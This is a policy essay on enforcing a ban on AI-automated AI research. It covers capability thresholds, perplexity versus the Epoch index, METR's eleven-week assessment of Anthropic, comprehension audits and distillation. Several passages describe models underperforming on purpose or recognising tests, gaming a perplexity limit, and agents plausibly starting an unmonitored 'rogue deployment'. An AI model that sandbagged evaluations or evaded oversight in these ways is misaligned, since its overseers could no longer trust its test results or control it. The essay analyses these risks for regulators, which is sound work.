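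All of this assumes that everyone involved wants the model to do well. Companies mostly do at the moment, because high scores attract customers. A ban would reverse the incentive, since a company could lose its main product if its model scored high. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests with software that recognised when a diesel car was being tested and cut pollution only then. An AI company could similarly train its model to be mediocre at research tasks or to refuse them. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of TasteVal's eight tasks, presumably because of ordinary safeguards, and Jaffe and Sherburn treated the refusals as missing data rather than failures. A law would need the same rule, because otherwise a company could pass by training its model to refuse.

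The model might underperform without any instruction from the company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limits of its assessment that models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, and may detect tests more often than it believes. A model that behaves differently under test for any reason gives an inspector a misleading result, whether or not it has lasting goals of its own.

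If a model might be failing on purpose, testers can train it briefly on good examples of the task, which often brings back a skill it has been hiding, or look for signs of deliberate failure in its reasoning. That training requires access to the weights or to the company's training tools, which outside evaluators seldom get. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. This was a sensible way to form a preliminary view of a cooperative company's model, but it would work poorly if the company were trying to hide something.

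Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to automating AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

Since a low test score proves so little, I think a capability threshold belongs in a licensing system rather than in a criminal offence. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove that the model has the ability, so every doubt about the test helps the company. In a licensing system, the company has to show that the model lacks the ability, much as a drug company has to show that a medicine is safe, so doubts about the test count against the company. But a regulator who took those doubts seriously might refuse nearly every strong model, because a company can't prove that nobody will ever get better results from the model.

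### General yardsticks

A regulator could limit general capability instead of testing research skill. The Ban RSI campaign suggests using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which estimates both how difficult each benchmark is and how capable each model is, so that models tested on different benchmarks can be placed on the same scale. A company that wanted a low score would have to make its model do badly on a wide range of tests, including ones its customers care about.

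The index also seems to track research skill fairly well, at least for existing models. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the compute multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points on the index before OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and has doubled with every 4.6 points since. The relationship is close in both periods, but the change between them is a serious problem for anyone setting a limit. A ten-point rise used to correspond to a 1.6-fold gain in research efficiency and now corresponds to a gain of about 4.5-fold. A legislator who had set a limit in 2025 using the old relationship would have allowed far more research skill than she intended.

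Epoch AI, which produces the index, has cautioned that acceleration on measures dominated by programming and mathematics may not extend to tasks where answers are harder to check. The index is also a poor guide to specialised models. A company could train a system that was excellent at AI research but mediocre at everything else, and its general score might look harmless.

Public scores are also incomplete. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models can argue that progress has hardly sped up, apart from one jump, but that this argument no longer holds once Anthropic's internal models are included. A limit on the index would need to cover internal models too.

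In late November 2026 OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), their suggested yardstick came from the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Before each token, the model gives a probability to every possible continuation. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then:

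perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing at random among ten options. Lower perplexity is better. Measuring it takes few resources and no human graders. Perplexity falls smoothly as developers use more computing power for pretraining, so a drop would be an early sign of a much larger model.

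Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered within days in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

These objections seem strong to me. Reinforcement learning after pretraining can make a model far better at hard problems without making it any better at predicting web pages, so a company near the limit would naturally focus on that kind of training. A company could also game the measure simply by mixing each prediction equally with random guessing. The model would still rank the same words first, but its perplexity would roughly double. An inspector with full access could undo this trick, but probably not every subtler one.

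Perplexity also has no obvious human baseline. People are worse at predicting the next token than even quite small language models, so AI passed human ability on this measure years before it could do any useful research. On present evidence, the index is the better measure for a rule about automated AI research. Perplexity might still be useful as a second check, since a company would find it awkward to explain why a model predicted text far better than its official test scores suggested.

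### Whether an exact line would track the danger

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked 25 researchers from frontier companies, universities and elsewhere about red lines. Twenty of them counted automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they were divided on whether a red line against it was a good idea, and even its supporters saw practical problems.

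A forecasting researcher at a non-profit described the main problem: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the intelligence explosion people fear. TasteVal fits this description rather well. It gives an exact number for eight tasks on one chip, but the fear is about thousands of chips and a succession of ever stronger models. "Autonomous self-improvement" is closer to the fear, but the researchers doubted that anyone could measure it. Some worried that enforcement would be extremely difficult or would require unjustifiable surveillance.

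They also disagreed about when a red line should apply. One set too early could block useful work, and one set too late would have no effect. A former frontier-company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Companies may find it harder to talk their way around a crude limit than to persuade a sophisticated regulator. Five participants clearly preferred transparency measures, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research, and others leaned the same way.

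The split is not a representative poll of the field, because Field and colleagues did not choose invitees at random, and most of the 182 people they invited did not take part. The interviews also took place in August and September 2025, before the faster progress that TasteVal found, so the head count is now more dated than the arguments.

One frontier-company researcher predicted that the world might reach a threshold such as automated AI research and find that it is "just like not that big of a deal", so that a ban would have blocked progress for nothing. Anthropic has now declared its own threshold met, and no catastrophe has followed. This only weakly supports the prediction, because the declaration rests on models still to come and METR treats the threshold as an early warning. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, even though it thought they might already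 have crossed the threshold. A threshold set early enough to leave time to act will nearly always look unimportant when it is crossed, and legislators who want one should expect pressure to move it then.

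## Finding out whether AI is being used to improve AI

Rented chips and training code would reveal that a hospital was doing AI research, but they are ordinary equipment at an AI company. An inspector could find plenty of both there without learning whether the company had broken an activity-based ban. She would have to find out what the company's models were doing, and most of that looks like ordinary programming. When Claude repairs Anthropic's training software, it reads logs, edits files and runs tests, just as it would for an airline's booking system.

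AI companies currently publish much of this information themselves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for August 2026. Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's research and development, meaning that it completes most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises. It at least collaborates on more than 90 per cent. A law against AI leading research would therefore affect about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, while a law against AI collaborating in it would affect nearly all. But companies publish such figures while they impress investors. If the figures could be used to convict someone, a company would have a strong reason to stop publishing them or to classify its work differently.

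### What an inspector could examine

Records of model use are the most direct evidence. A company that runs its own model can store every request and every action an agent takes, so an inspector could trace an experiment back to see whether an engineer asked for one particular function or told the model to find a better training method overnight. There would be far too many transcripts to read, so the inspector would need AI to sort them, preferably not the company's own.

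A company could defeat this check by running a copy of the model on machines that keep no records, or by giving the project a misleading name. Its staff could also use AI on their own computers. Bodkin and colleagues note that outsiders can track such use only if staff volunteer the information, if someone audits or closely monitors the machines, or if someone uses software to guess which work came from AI.

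Even an honest company may not have complete records. In the first half of 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how they were used. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which they would run without anyone knowing.

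Records of computing power are harder to falsify, because chips are expensive and someone has to pay for the electricity they use. An inspector could use these records to learn how much computing power goes to training, experiments and serving customers. She would learn much less about who designed the experiments, because a run planned by Claude uses the same chips as one planned by a person. An AI agent also uses computing power to plan an experiment, but this puts much the same load on a chip as answering a customer.

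A company could exploit this by recording its research agents as customer service, or by renting chips through another firm. Very large projects would be hard to hide. Bodkin and colleagues point out that AI companies already track the resources their big projects use, though that only helps if the managers doing the tracking aren't helping to hide the project.

Software teams keep a dated record of every code change, usually with the names of its author and reviewer. The volume of code in this record can suggest automation even when the author's name does not. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates from this, on disputed assumptions, that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output.

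Bodkin and colleagues studied public AI projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and found traceable AI use in 17 per cent of proposed changes by mid-2026. They treat this as a minimum because it counts only changes where the programmer or the tool left a mark. A company could quickly remove such marks, but it would have more trouble explaining the increase in its code output.

Employees know things that no record contains, such as whether their manager reads what she approves. How reliable their answers are depends on the question. Who chose an experiment is a matter of fact, but employees asked how much faster AI makes them would mostly be guessing. METR (2026) found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report was weak evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Earlier METR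 research had shown that people seldom give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises similar doubts about another of the company's surveys, including what the question was and how long people spent on it.

A company that wanted to cheat could restrict the project to a few trusted people, many of whom would own its shares. Legal protection for whistleblowers would make that riskier, since any one of those people could expose the project.

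Resident auditors could use all of this evidence together and ask about anything that didn't fit. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees work in its offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, but plant owners must let them in, whereas Anthropic invited its auditors and can require them to redact sensitive findings. Amodei's proposed law would require laboratories to host evaluators, though a company could still keep important conversations from six evaluators by holding them somewhere else.

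### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the closest thing to a trial of such an inspection. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any speed-up came from AI, but it was not looking for a violation.

METR's study of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. Its list of the data, quoted by Mowshowitz, includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for training, test scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR did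 not ask to try the unreleased models itself. But it did learn when each model became available to most employees, so it could put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

Its main published measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the growth in scores after October 2025 with the growth between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
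|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for clearly specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have been a surprise |
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same tests | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The interval in the second row is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers uncertainty about each model's score but not the choice of models, and that most of the alternative analyses fit the data about equally well. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later growth look more impressive than it was. METR based its overall judgement partly on other evidence, and not everyone on the team shared that judgement.

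Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects that such tests mostly contain problems whose answers a computer can check. Developers train their models on such problems, so higher scores need not mean the models are better at the rest of research. He describes an experiment in which AI agents tackled questions from unpublished conference papers. They could build the experimental set-up but did not change course when an approach was obviously failing. This is a fair caveat to the doubling, and METR confines its estimate to well-specified tasks for much the same reason.

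METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

The share credited to AI is the number an enforcer would care about most, and it is also the least secure. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&amp;D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments. He uses a model in which:

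software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

Labour here includes work by AI. If AI doubles the labour and the company also doubles the computing power, progress doubles, and on a logarithmic scale the extra chips account for 45 per cent of the gain. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration falls below half when the extra research computing is counted. He takes this as a reason to regulate computing power for research. If AI's help is the reason for buying the chips, though, AI arguably deserves some of the credit for them too. Even so, an inspector who saw only the faster progress could not tell how much came from AI and how much from the chips.

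In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows that the figure can be consistent with a doubling of overall progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. For overall progress to double while computing power grows at its old rate, better methods have to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast. If finding those methods depends equally on labour and experiments, and only labour increases, labour has to increase by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. These steps are all rough, but the result is close to the employees' figure.

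### What Anthropic kept back

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR states that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and, according to Cotra, METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current speed-up. Anthropic explained that the information could accelerate other AI developers. That is plausible, since a detailed account of what makes research faster would be very useful to a competitor, but the redactions leave readers unable to check the conclusion. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it would not have resolved every question.

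The November terms were still better than some earlier ones, because METR could at least disclose when something important was missing. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of a review that METR published in October, although it made no redactions, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

Bot Mutiny reports that, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. Anyone enforcing a ban that exempts safety research would need to make the same check.

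METR takes no payment for its work, but companies give it access and free use of their models, according to the Associated Press (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. A government inspector with a legal right to enter would not face that risk.

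Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI had not yet made its research faster by a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, and METR calculated from that version's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Outsiders with access only to the public version would have gotten a noticeably different impression.

It is encouraging for enforcement that a small team needed only eleven weeks to produce a rough estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But Anthropic had invited the team in, and the team depended on it for data and interviews. If the same facts could have sent executives to prison, lawyers would have chosen the documents and sat in on the interviews. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could bring out the redacted evidence, but a subpoena is a poor way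 to get engineers to explain what the data mean.

The assessment also measured an effect, while an activity-based ban forbids an act. A doubled pace would not prove that any particular experiment was illegal, and an illegal project that failed might leave the pace unchanged.

### Approval without understanding

Some rules avoid the need to measure AI's contribution by requiring a person to approve the work. ControlAI's draft bill does this, and so does the red line that scientists drew in Beijing. Approvals are easy to inspect because each has a name and a date, but they prove very little unless the approver understood the work.

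An approver who can't follow the code has to rely on the test results, and the AI was trying to make the tests pass. Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension "meaningless" and conclude that the Beijing red line requires companies to keep people who understand the code AI writes for them.

There are signs that this understanding is declining. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who says he "barely" looks at raw code any more. An Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Bodkin and colleagues also cite a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin, in which programmers who used AI to learn a new software library understood it less well and were not significantly faster on average.

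Their own figures from GitHub support this. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code from a typical regular contributor rose by 183 per cent. Meanwhile, the number of human comments per thousand lines fell to 36 per cent of its old level for changes with traceable AI use, and to 46 per cent for other changes. These figures come from public projects, not frontier laboratories. Each line now gets less attention, but not necessarily because reviewers have become lazy. If people write about as many comments as before on nearly three times as much code, the rate per line will fall by roughly this much.

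### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues proposed in October 2026 to test directly whether people understand the work they are responsible for. Auditors would choose a piece of work, such as a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to the training recipe, and study it without telling the people responsible. They would then call those people at short notice to a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, much like the oral examination of a doctoral thesis. The team could use AI to find and display files, but not to answer questions.

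For any question about the design, the software's behaviour or the reasons for a decision, at least one person present must know the answer well. The team must also understand the results well, but nobody has to explain why the trained network behaves as it does, since the whole industry is bad at that. The auditors look for evidence that the team had this understanding when it approved the work, so that people can't pass by studying just before the audit.

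If the team fails, the company has to pause the release of anything that depends on the work, including systems for internal use, until the team repairs the gap. A team with smaller gaps gets a conditional pass with a deadline. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw affected releases. Individuals are not supposed to be penalized for a poor result, because people who fear for their jobs will hide what they don't know.

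Auditors could not examine everything, but they could learn a lot from a random sample. If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding an example. If only 5 per cent would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. Random audits are therefore good at detecting a widespread habit of approving work without reading it, but they would probably miss a single secret project. Even if that project were on the auditors' list of 200, 17 random audits would have only an 8.5 per cent chance of picking it.

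Nobody has tried these audits at a frontier company yet. The auditors would have to be about as expert as the people they examine, and most such experts already work for the companies or would like to. Bodkin and colleagues also worry that auditors who depend on a company for access or income may hesitate to fail it. They think a strong remedy would be to make audits compulsory and not let companies choose their auditors.

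A larger limitation for supporters of a ban is that a company could pass every audit while AI did nearly all the work. The audits would limit research to the speed at which people can understand it, which may be several times faster than they could do it themselves. They would therefore make a law requiring human approval meaningful, but they could not enforce *A Narrow Path*'s rule against a "major role" for AI.

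### Data, feedback and distillation

Some cases would remain doubtful even if an inspector knew every fact. Large collections of web pages now contain a good deal of AI-written text, so a company that trains on them uses AI output whether it wants to or not. A ban that covered this would stop nearly all pretraining, because no filter can reliably find such text. At the other extreme, a company might deliberately use AI to improve AI by having its best model write millions of worked problems, keeping the ones that pass an automatic check and training the next model on them. An inspector would have a fair chance of detecting this, since a job of that size uses a lot of computing power and leaves a large dataset behind.

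A sensible rule could therefore cover data that a developer generates or selects with AI for training, and exclude AI text that ends up in the training data unintentionally. It would still have to address cases where a coding assistant's solutions for customers later become training data. Because those solutions were not produced for training, the offence would have to be the developer's decision to train on them.

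AI feedback is harder to classify. In 2022 Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, a method in which a model compares pairs of answers according to written principles, and the company uses those judgements to train a model to be less harmful. The AI greatly influences what the trained model becomes, but people wrote the principles and designed the method, and the AI did no research in the usual sense. Salvaggio quotes a technical paper that describes every improvement loop as "a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment". This description captures what is worrying about AI feedback, but a legal test based on it would also cover a simple program that checks sums.

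Distillation is another doubtful case. In 2023, researchers at Stanford spent less than $600 to train Alpaca, a small chatbot, by fine-tuning a Meta model on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had generated. OpenAI's model improved Meta's, but the result was not better than OpenAI's model, so it did not advance the frontier. Companies often distill their own best models into cheaper versions, and banning this would raise prices for customers while doing little to prevent an intelligence explosion.

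Drafters could exempt distillation when the student is no more capable than the teacher, which an inspector could check with capability tests. However, a cheaper model of equal skill would still let a company run more research agents. The exemption would also need a limit on repetition. Otherwise, a company could give the student extra tools and time to reason, train a slightly better student on its best answers, and repeat the process until the result was well ahead of the original teacher.

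Under ControlAI's draft, all of these practices would probably be legal if a person approved the recipe in advance. That again raises the question of whether the person understood what they approved.

### Disclosure before a ban

The IFP report of August 2026 argues for finding out more before taking drastic action. Its example of a badly reasoned measure is a broad ban on new data centres, which it warns politicians might adopt in a panic. The argument is also relevant to a ban on automated research, since legislators would be forbidding something that nobody outside the companies could reliably see.

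When IFP wrote, Anthropic's tests suggested that its Mythos models had started a faster trend, but Epoch AI's independent figures showed no recent speed-up. IFP therefore looked for policies that would be worth having even if automated research turned out to be harmless. Such policies should target only serious and irreversible harms, slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, avoid disadvantaging careful companies and countries, and avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

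Its 23 recommendations begin with disclosure. Companies would publish information about how far they have automated their research, and Congress would require reports on incidents and on how companies manage the risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government office that tests AI models, would get at least $84 million a year.

IFP also wants a consortium of government and industry to develop verification technology, test it on real hardware and build a fully verifiable data centre. Such technology is meant to let outsiders confirm what a company's chips are doing without relying on the company's word. If it could do this without exposing trade secrets, it would remove much of the reason for redactions like Anthropic's. It would matter even more between countries, because China is very unlikely to let American auditors work in its laboratories. IFP recommends using the existing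 dialogue between the two governments to prepare verification measures.

The METR assessment supports the case for disclosure, since it gave the public much better evidence within three months of IFP's report. Its result also makes waiting look more dangerous. IFP cites a simple METR forecast in which AI does more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032, but company leaders expect full automation by 2028. A verifiable data centre could easily take until then to design and build, and publishing figures about automated research does not slow that research in the meantime.

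Legislators could pass a ban without perfect verification, as they have with tax evasion and insider trading. But much of what METR studied existed because Anthropic had found it useful to measure its own progress. Under a ban, a company would have little reason to keep records that could be used to convict it, so a law requiring such records would have to take effect no later than the ban.
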